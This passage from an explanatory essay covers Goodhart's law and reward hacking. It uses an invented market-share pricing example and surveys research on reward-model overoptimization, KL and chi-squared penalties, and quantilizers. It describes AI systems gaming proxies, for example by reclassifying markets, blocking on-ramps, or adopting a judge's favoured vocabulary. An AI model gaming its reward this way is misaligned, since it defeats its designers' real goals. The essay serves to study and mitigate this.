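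Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with a different goal. Suppose a manager's bonus depends on RMS, and the firm has 30% of the invented market, which is an RMS of 0.43. In the northern region, it sells $250m a year and its rival sells $150m. If the manager persuades the board that the north is the relevant market, RMS rises to 1.67 while profit stays at $37.2m. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. An AI system with any say in how the company classifies its sales could do the same as the manager.

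The mechanisms can also combine. A pricing system might use discounts that do not improve quality to push the firm's market share into a range that nobody has observed.

### What the reward leaves out

None of this proves that the goal has to fall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) looks for conditions under which it must. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and the designer wants more of each. The reward includes only J of them, where J is less than L. A constraint, like a shared budget, limits how much of all the attributes the world can contain at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

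Their example is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and wants the sum of the four to be as high as possible. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

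Suppose, with invented figures, that the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the two rewarded attributes, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when each attribute stands at 5. The reward is then 10 and can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources. If diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and quality and no diversity or well-being. The reward has risen to about 14.1, but the total has fallen to the same figure, below the 16 at the start.

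If the system settles anywhere, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on a rewarded attribute. That would raise the reward, so the system would not have settled yet.

A pricing system rewarded for market share is in much the same position. Money is the shared budget, and the reward doesn't count margin. As long as the firm has some margin left and a lower price would win another customer, cutting the price raises the reward.

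Such trades can be good at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the amount the goal gains from it per unit of budget it uses. In the recommendation example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the amount. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and only 0.07 for diversity, so giving up some diversity for revenue serves the goal. Trades stop helping when the sensitivities are equal, which in this example happens when all four attributes are at 5 and every sensitivity is 0.1. After that, the system gives up more value than it gains. The reward can't reflect this turning point because it contains no information about the omitted attributes.

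Their main theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push the designer's utility below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if the problem satisfies a condition called compactness. Compactness loosely means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if sensitivities shrink towards zero as an attribute grows.

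The proof depends on several assumptions that may not hold for a real system. The budget must bind, so that more of one thing eventually means less of another. The reward must never level off, the optimization must run to completion, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall a long way. If the system could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in reward under a suitably designed proxy would be a real gain.

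### Neth's objections

Neth keeps the argument about floors but rejects compactness, which he finds both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm in a given case. His happiness-and-beauty example satisfies compactness, yet a society that starts with 2 units of each ends up slightly better off after maximizing happiness alone, because beauty can't fall below zero.

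Compactness is too strong an assumption because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. For example, the shareholders of a limited company can't lose more than they put in. If their goal is the value of their shares, compactness fails and the theorem doesn't apply, even though a system that chases market share could still lose them everything they put in.

He offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every state where the goal is at its highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its floor, so it can't end in one of those states. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then end in a state worse than today's.

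The invented market doesn't fit the model exactly, because share and margin rise together up to a 50% share, but it shows how the conditions differ. Here the omitted feature is margin, and its lowest value is 4%. Minimal Balance holds because profit is highest at a margin of about 12%. At a margin of 4%, the firm earns at most $40m, so Actual Balance holds for a firm that starts at a 50% share but fails for one that starts at 30%. Actual Balance therefore depends on the starting point, as does Laidlaw and co-authors' definition of reward hacking.

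Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove, since it is already a claim about what happens when an omitted feature falls to its minimum. But a company can check whether it holds. Managers who don't know what profit would be at a 90% share may still be able to say whether any share could make up for selling at the lowest possible margin. They don't need exact figures, because the condition depends only on which outcomes are better than others.

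Neth also points out that the argument about floors requires only that the reward rises with the proxy. The goal needn't depend on the proxy directly. The argument can therefore apply to market share, even though a company's owners have no reason to value it for its own sake.

He defines ideal proxy loss as the difference between the best possible outcome and the outcome of maximizing the proxy. In the invented market, this loss is about $47m a year. If measuring profit properly and training the system on it would cost less than that, the company should train on profit rather than maximize RMS.

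These results describe where optimization ends up, but not how soon performance on the goal starts to fall, which a designer who plans to stop early needs to know.

### Measuring the turn in language models

Finding a turning point requires measuring the goal repeatedly as optimization continues. When the goal is human approval, that takes many expensive judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the people with a large reward model (a model trained to score answers as people would). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the goal. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels.

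The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

To measure how far the optimization had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the base policy, and grows as the two move apart. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

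best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the base policy, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. Roughly, α represents how useful the proxy is at first, and β represents how quickly it becomes less useful.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out.

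With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. Under best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per question, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. In this example, a designer could easily pass the peak but would never sample enough to end up worse off than at the start.

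Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, which made the peak higher and moved it further out. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and the researchers found no equally simple rule for the effect of data. Making the language model itself larger barely moved the peak, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

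"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in a proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Normally distributed noise alone would have left the gold score rising, so the observed fall must come from something else or from noise with heavier tails.

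However, the gold model is not a person, so the experiment can't measure any gap between what the model scores highly and what people want. The proxies may also share some of its errors, since they are the same kind of model. KL distances aren't comparable across methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. The researchers also warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that can manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

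### Later measurements

The rise and fall also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, using the language model GPT-4's judgments to measure progress toward the goal. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features being overused. Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

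Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question of data. They derive theoretically that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. If K is smaller, more optimization would help. If log M is smaller, the data have run out of useful information, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7, to it.

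They tested the data part of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and plain log M explained 99.0%, which made the two statistically indistinguishable. The square root fit better for larger proxies. With either formula, returns to data diminish steeply. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, as the experiment did, raises √log M by only about 40%. The tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed language model and used no human judges, so nobody yet knows how well the rule carries over to full training on human preferences.

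Language models are now also used as judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that the peak gold score is associated with the size of the judge and the size of the model being trained. This is compatible with the earlier finding about model size, which concerned where the peak comes and how much a model gains. Larger models had better scores to begin with, so their peaks could still be higher. The evidence is thin, since the paper fits six coefficients to 16 configurations, and the paper disclaims any universal law.

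### When the goal does not fall

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the name overstates the result. The theorem covers best-of-n and similar methods, which shift their choices steadily towards higher proxy scores as optimization increases. They prove that, under these methods, performance on the goal can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

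The invented market can produce the rise and fall. Suppose the firm draws n pricing plans at random, each equally likely to lead to any share from 0 to 100%, and adopts the plan with the highest share. Its average profit, in millions of dollars, is then

40n/(n + 1) + 400n/((n + 2)(n + 3)).

| Plans drawn | Average share | Average profit ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 66.7 |
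| 4 | 80% | 70.1 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.0 |
| 22 | 96% | 52.9 |
| 100 | 99% | 43.4 |

The firm does best when it draws four plans, and with 22 or more it does worse than if it had picked one at random. Share and profit have a correlation of 0.81 across all possible plans, but the result of heavy optimization depends almost entirely on the few plans with the very highest shares.

Khalaf and colleagues found the same thing in an experiment with 60,000 answers to one question. They made the proxy agree perfectly with the goal except among the highest-scoring answers, where the goal fell as the proxy rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, always taking the highest-scoring answer did noticeably worse than a gentler selection rule once there were about 50 or more samples to choose from.

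The pattern depends on the range of plans. Drawing more plans would always raise average profit if no plan could take the firm beyond a 70% share, and would always lower it if every plan led to a share above 75%. In business, average profit could also conceivably fall and then rise, because Uslay and colleagues found that middle-sized firms performed poorly.

Some errors in a proxy do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If the company's accounts overstated profit by $5m at every level of market share, a system rewarded for reported profit would still stop at 71%, because the error doesn't change which share is most profitable.

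A proxy can also be uncertain without being misleading. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the proxy is the best possible forecast of the goal given the available comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy further can stop helping, but it can't lower the goal on average. For a company, such a forecast would have to allow for everything the managers don't know about market shares the company has never had, which a straight line drawn through past records doesn't do.

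Staying close to the base policy does not guarantee safety, though. Wahi explains that a small change is enough to exploit the proxy's mistake if that mistake lies close to what the system already does. He reports that a revised prompt raised a model's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge scored highly. The model became no more precise at its actual task of finding defects.

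A designer should expect a turning point if raising the proxy uses up something that the goal needs but the reward omits, and if the system can keep raising the proxy until the loss outweighs the gain. A pricing system rewarded for relative market share meets the first condition because it gives up margin to gain share. Whether it meets the second depends on how large the firm can get. Most firms would run out of money or factory space long before they reached 71% of any market. Cutting prices to gain share tends to be unprofitable, so these firms' profit is more likely to fall from the first price cut than to rise first.

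## Limiting how far training pushes the proxy

If profit falls from the first price cut, a company shouldn't train its pricing system to gain share. Limiting the training helps only when the proxy and the goal rise together at first and later diverge, as they do in the invented market once share passes 71%. The designer can then keep the proxy in the reward and limit how hard the system pursues it. Methods for doing this differ in what the designer must know beforehand and how much of the available gain they give up.

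### Stopping when the measured goal stops rising

The simplest method is early stopping. The designer saves a copy of the system at intervals during training, measures how well each copy serves the goal, and keeps the best one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* gives the example of image recognition, where engineers regularly test the system on images it doesn't train on and stop when its errors on those images start to rise, even if its errors on the training images are still falling. The article compares this to Intel, which audited its long pursuit of processor clock speed, found that its chips were overheating while real performance improved less and less, and switched to a more balanced set of measures.

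Suppose the company starts at a 50% share in the invented market and saves a copy of the AI after every ten points gained. In test runs, the copies earn yearly profits of $70.0m, $81.6m, $86.8m, $83.2m and $68.4m. The company keeps the 70% copy, which earns only $0.1m less than the best possible profit. This took five measurements of profit, whereas rewarding profit directly would have required one for every step of training. Early stopping can therefore be practical when the goal is too slow or expensive to measure to use as a reward.

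Measurement errors can lead the company to choose the wrong copy. If each profit figure has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of $5m, the copy at 80% will look better than the copy at 70% about three times in ten. Comparing many copies on the same small test also favors whichever copy got lucky, so the company should measure the winner again on fresh data. It also shouldn't always stop training the first time profit falls, because profit may dip for middle-sized firms and then recover. Training past a dip takes only computing time in a simulation, but it costs money in a real market.

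### Stopping without measuring the goal

A designer who can't measure the goal during training can still stop in time if they know how far the proxy and the goal can disagree. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to derive a rule for when to stop.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later events counting for less. A state is the situation the system is in, such as the firm's current market share. The list is a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of state and action. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that combination, so every reward function has a direction in this space along which total reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's direction measures how much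 the two disagree.

The possible policies are points in a solid with flat faces. Training that raises the proxy as steeply as possible moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is less than 90°, the goal always rises during the straight part of the path. But each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and the path may end up more than 90° from the goal's direction, after which the goal falls.

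Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. If the path currently runs at an angle φ to the proxy, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the goal. The designer should stop when that sum passes 90°, which happens when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the fastest possible gain.

With θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest rate. If the path slides along a face at 50° to the proxy, adding θ gives 80°, which is below 90°, so training continues. If the next face is at 65°, the sum is 95° and training stops. If the real angle between proxy and goal is only 20°, the goal would still have risen along that second face, and stopping gives up that gain.

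Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments, goals and proxies. Without the rule, performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost an average of 10 to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the other cases there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early had no benefit. The researchers recommend the rule mainly for settings where avoiding a fall is essential.

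Overestimating θ only makes training stop too soon, but underestimating it can lead to as much overoptimization as having no stopping rule. The managers can't work out θ from a correlation in past records, such as their 0.999, because the angle also depends on states that nobody has recorded. They would learn more about θ by asking experts to judge some outcomes at shares above 50%. For a large system, the occupancy measure is also hard to estimate.

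### A penalty for moving away from the base policy

Instead of stopping training at some point, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the system moves away from its base policy. This is called regularization. The most common version appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models against reward models. The system maximizes

average proxy score − w × KL divergence from the base policy,

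where w is a weight that the designer chooses. The best policy under this objective multiplies the base policy's probability of each choice by exp(score / w), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the following invented example, the firm chooses among plans that lead to a market share of 50, 70 or 90%, and each plan's score is that share in percentage points.

| Weight w | Chance of 50% | Chance of 70% | Chance of 90% | Average profit ($m a year) |
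|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 80% | 18% | 2% | 73.0 |
| 20 | 56% | 34% | 10% | 75.6 |
| 10 | 25% | 41% | 34% | 76.4 |
| 5 | 1% | 14% | 85% | 71.0 |

A weight of 10 works better than 20, but at 5 the firm ends up worse off than under its base policy. The designer can't find the best weight from the scores alone, so someone has to measure profit at several weights or guess. Even the best weight earns about $76.5m, while always choosing the 70% plan would earn $86.8m. The penalty slows the move towards higher shares, but training still raises the chance of the 90% plan by a larger factor than the chance of the 70% plan.

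### When a small penalty allows an enormous score

A KL penalty can fail much more badly if the base policy occasionally produces enormous scores. Relative market share (RMS) has no upper limit, so such scores are possible. Suppose the base policy has an x² chance of leaving the rival with less than a fraction x of the market. The firm then gets more than half of the market one time in four, and more than 99.9% of it one time in a million. Its average RMS is 1 and its average profit is $40.0m. The table compares two ways of changing this invented policy.

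| Policy | Average RMS | KL divergence | Average profit ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Draw two plans and keep the one with the larger share | 1.7 | 0.19 | 56.8 |
| Take more than 99.9% of the market one time in 100, otherwise act as before | 21 | 0.08 | 40.0 |

Drawing two plans raises profit by $16.8m. The policy that occasionally takes almost the whole market adds nothing to profit, but it scores higher at any weight on the divergence penalty because it has a much higher relative market share (RMS) and a smaller divergence.

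Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's scores under the base policy have a heavy tail and a finite average, no limit on KL divergence, however small, caps the score a policy can achieve. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and the goal itself has no heavy tail, a policy within the limit can score very high and still serve the goal no better than the base policy.

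Raising the probability of a rare event from q to p adds only about p × log(p/q) to the KL divergence. To raise its average score by 1, a policy needs to reach a score of t only about one time in t. Under a heavy tail, scores of t are rare but not extremely rare, so the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the added divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. Under a bell curve, the logarithm grows with the square of t, so the added divergence keeps rising. Plain market share can't exceed 100%, so using it instead of relative market share stops a policy from raising its average through rare, extreme scores.

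Kwa and colleagues also show that the penalty works if errors have light tails and are independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit. The designer can then reach any level of the goal by reducing the penalty's weight. They tested two publicly available reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores mostly resembled bell curves, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extremely high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have added about 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average score.

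These tests can't rule out higher scores elsewhere, since nobody can search every possible text. Even if the tail is heavy, training may not find the useless policy. The proof shows only that such a policy exists, and Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed weight would more likely increase both the score and the divergence.

Light tails aren't enough for safety either, because a scorer's errors often depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose a scorer makes errors only on middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large errors, so selecting more strictly on score never leads to excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF works as well as it does.

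### Penalizing unfamiliar states

A penalty on actions alone can miss large changes in their outcomes. A pricing system that charges slightly less than usual each day differs little from its base policy on any one day, but after several years it may have driven its rival out of the market.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize changes in how often the system visits each combination of state and action. They start from a precise account of what makes a proxy reasonable. A proxy is r-correlated with the goal if

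r = average of [(proxy − its average) / σ_proxy] × [(goal − its average) / σ_goal]

is greater than zero. The averages and the standard deviations σ cover the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The definition allows any disagreement, however large, in states that the base policy never reaches.

They measure the system's movement with the chi-squared divergence:

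χ² = average of (new frequency / base frequency) − 1,

where the average runs over the states and actions that the new policy visits. The chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly than KL to unfamiliar behavior. If a system takes an action half the time that its base policy took one time in 1,000, that action contributes about 3 to the KL divergence but 250 to χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

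gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²].

The designer can't observe the left side but can raise the right side by training on the proxy with a penalty of σ_proxy × √(1 − r²) × √χ². The penalty shrinks as the correlation improves. If the right side ends up above zero, the goal must have improved. The paper also shows that almost every penalty on actions alone fails to provide such a guarantee.

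Estimating χ² requires a second network, a discriminator, that learns to distinguish the trained system's states and actions from the base policy's. Its confidence indicates how much more often the trained system visits each one than the base policy does.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is to cut total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. The table shows how well each policy served the goal (higher is better).

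| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
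| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty produced worse results on the goal than the base policy every time. In traffic and insulin dosing, training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the goal itself. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11%, perhaps because the best policies there are very different from the base policy. A penalty on the states alone achieved about 20% in that simulation. For the language model, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing states because each answer is a single choice. The χ² penalty had only a small advantage over KL in that test, where the goal was a larger reward model's score, not a human judgment.

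The researchers tried several penalty weights, and these results are for the one that did best on the goal. A designer who couldn't measure the goal might choose a worse weight. However, the researchers found that the χ² penalty on states and actions worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions alone, which makes a bad choice less likely.

### Training for the worst goal that fits

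Many different goals can have the same correlation with a proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a system to do as well as possible on whichever of these goals it serves worst.

To find the worst case, measure everything in standard deviations under the base policy and split the goal into two parts:

goal = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder.

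The remainder is everything about the goal that the proxy doesn't track, which for market share might include the cost of discounts. It has no correlation with the proxy under the base policy, but training can still change it. If training raises the proxy by g, the remainder can fall by at most √(χ² − g²), so

guaranteed gain in goal = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This is the exact worst case for a given r, so it is never lower than the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues.

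Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy follows a bell curve under the base policy, and training shifts that curve up by g but changes nothing else about the system's behavior. Then χ² is e^(g²) − 1, and the formula gives the following results.

| Rise in proxy (g) | χ² | Gain in goal if the remainder stays the same | Guaranteed gain | Earlier guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
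| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 1.25 | 3.77 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 1.20 | −0.30 | −0.31 |

The guaranteed gain is greatest when training raises the proxy by about 0.77 standard deviations, and it falls to zero at about 1.34. It rises and falls like profit in the invented market, but it is only a lower bound on the change in the goal. The −0.30 in the last row means that the designer can no longer rule out a loss of that size, not that a loss was measured. By the same calculation, the goal could also have risen by as much as 2.70. A designer who stops at 0.77 gets the best guarantee but may give up a great deal if raising the proxy further would still raise the goal.

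The penalty grows so fast that even with a correlation of r = 0.999, the guarantee holds only up to about 2.9 standard deviations. The guarantee also fails if the system enters a state the base policy never visited, because χ² is then infinite. For example, if the firm's share never exceeded 50% under its base policy, a system that raises it to 60% has no guarantee.

The designer also has to know the correlation, r. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the goal on a sample of the base policy's states and actions, calculating a confidence interval for the correlation, and using the lower end of the interval as r. If 100 independent measurements give a correlation of 0.8, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is about 0.72. Using that value reduces the guaranteed gain at g = 0.75 from 0.34 to 0.23, and no gain is guaranteed from some point before g reaches 1.25.

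Liu and colleagues compared their method with the χ² penalty in the same five environments. They rescaled all results so that the base policy scores zero.

| Environment | Goal, χ² penalty | Goal, worst-case training | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
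| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in all five environments, often by a very large amount. It did less for the actual goal in three of them, because it also prepared the AI for goals that turned out not to be the real one.

Every worst-case figure is still negative, however, and the base policy would have scored zero. A method that found the best worst-case policy would score at least zero, because it could keep the base policy, so training fell well short of what the theory allows. One possible reason is that the discriminator was undertrained. In this comparison, the χ² penalty left the pandemic policy worse than its base policy, although Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement. When Liu and colleagues trained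 the discriminator more thoroughly, the same penalty produced a gain of 1.18.

Knowing more about the goal helps. In a variant of the method, Liu and colleagues assume the goal is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known quantities such as speed and the distance between cars. With the right list of quantities, the worst case was slightly positive in both environments where they tried this variant, but it became slightly negative when the goal also depended on something missing from the list.

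A badly chosen r can make the system serve the goal worse than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues trained systems with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the language model, and this happened in 23 of the 36 combinations of r and environment. In traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 led to an improvement. Setting r too low isn't reliably safer in practice, even though a lower r always gives a more cautious guarantee in the formula.

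### Choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimization without estimating a correlation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with a system whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring action, Taylor's quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often the base policy would choose it. With q = 1 it follows the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

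A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, for any cost that can't be negative, including costs nobody thought to put in the reward. Suppose one in 10,000 plans drawn from the base policy would provoke a competition lawsuit costing $500m. The base policy's expected cost is then $50,000. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's is at most $500,000, while a maximizer might choose such a plan every time.

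The limit also blocks the policy that exploited RMS. That policy took more than 99.9% of the market one time in 100, which made that outcome 10,000 times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make it at most ten times as likely.

The bound is much less useful against a steady loss of profit. In the earlier invented case, where the firm's plans are equally likely to lead to any share from 0 to 100%, picking a plan at random earns $53.3m on average. Choosing from the half with the highest shares earns $75.8m, from the top tenth $55.4m, and from the top hundredth $41.8m. A random plan falls $33.6m short of the best possible profit, so with q = 0.1 the bound would allow a shortfall of $336m, which is more than the firm could lose in this market. The bound protects against disasters that are rare under the base policy, but the designer still has to choose q well to earn a good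 profit.

A designer also can't assume that a smaller q will bring more benefit. Kwa and colleagues analyzed selection above a score threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does, and showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, performance on the goal can fall back to its average under the base policy. The system then takes on extra risk for almost no gain.

Repeated choices also weaken the protection. If a quantilizer chooses from the top tenth each month for a year, a particular sequence of twelve choices can become up to 10¹² times as likely as under the base policy. The company could avoid this by having the system choose among yearly plans, but it would then need a base policy for whole plans, and the system could no longer react each month.

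### Distance does not show whether the proxy still works

Penalties and quantilizers limit how far a system moves from familiar behavior, but they don't measure whether the proxy still serves the goal. Suppose two firms in the invented market have base policies whose market shares vary by the same amount, one around 40% and the other around 80%. Raising the average share by five points incurs the same KL or χ² penalty at both firms, but it raises yearly profit by about $8m at the first and lowers it by about $6m at the second. A designer who first measured the correlation between share and profit at the second firm would find it negative and wouldn't train on share. But if the designer trained the system at the first firm and then moved it to the second, the penalty would give it no reason to behave differently.

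The same penalties also discourage changes that would help. If the pricing system found a new kind of contract that customers and the firm both preferred, training would penalize that contract as much as a ruinous discount that the base policy was equally unlikely to offer.

Stopping early on measured profit avoids some of this, because the company can see when profit falls. But the finished system has learned only to hold a share of about 70%, not to detect falling profit itself. If a new kind of competitor later moved the turning point down to 55%, the system would keep aiming for 70% until someone measured profit again.

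## Changing the reward so that more proxy stops paying

Early stopping and penalties leave the proxy in the reward unchanged, so a system rewarded for relative market share (RMS) still scores higher at a 90% share than at 71%. A designer can instead rewrite the reward so that it stops rising near the turning point. Several obvious ways to do this fail even when the designer knows exactly where profit peaks, as in the invented market.

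### Repairs to the invented reward

The table shows where a thorough optimizer would take the firm under seven different rewards.

| Reward | Final share | Profit there ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|
| RMS | 100% | 40.0 |
| Share | 100% | 40.0 |
| Logarithm of RMS | 100% | 40.0 |
| Profit plus $1m per unit of RMS | 100% | 40.0 |
| Profit plus $1m per point of share | 81% | 82.2 |
| RMS, capped at 2.5 | 71% | 86.9 |
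| Profit, with a minimum share of 50% | 71% | 86.9 |

With a single rival, share equals RMS / (1 + RMS), so it is already a version of relative market share (RMS) with diminishing returns and an upper limit. Rewarding share still takes the firm to 100%, because the reward keeps rising, even if slowly. The logarithm of RMS is worse because its slope at share s is 1/s + 1/(1 − s), which is 4 at 50% and 11.1 at 90%. An extra point of share therefore adds more reward at 90% than at 50%.

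Even if the reward includes profit, RMS eventually outweighs any loss of profit because it has no upper limit. With $1m of reward per unit of RMS, the firm scores about 89 at the profit peak and about 142 at a 99% share. The mixed reward has a small peak at a share of about 73%, then falls, and doesn't regain that height until about 98%. A system that tries only small changes would stop at 73% and appear to work, so a designer could easily miss the problem. A system that could plan a larger jump would find the higher reward beyond 98%.

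Plain share does less damage in a mixture because it can't exceed 100%. At a weight of $1m per point, it moves the firm from 71% to 81%, which costs $4.7m a year. Only a weight of at least $3.6m per point would push the firm to 100%.

A cap makes the reward equal to RMS up to a limit and constant above it. The limit doesn't have to be exact, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Any cap between 1.6 and 4.2 costs less than $5m a year. But a cap only removes the incentive to gain more share. If the firm started with a 90% share, the system would already have the full reward and no incentive to reduce that share.

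The last repair turns market share into a constraint. The system maximizes profit but has to keep at least half the market, so it can't give up customers for one year of higher profit, and it gets no reward for share itself. This requires a usable measure of profit, which the company may not have. If the measure covers only the current year, the system may stay at 50% and never make the investments that would take it to 71%.

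### What happens above the cap

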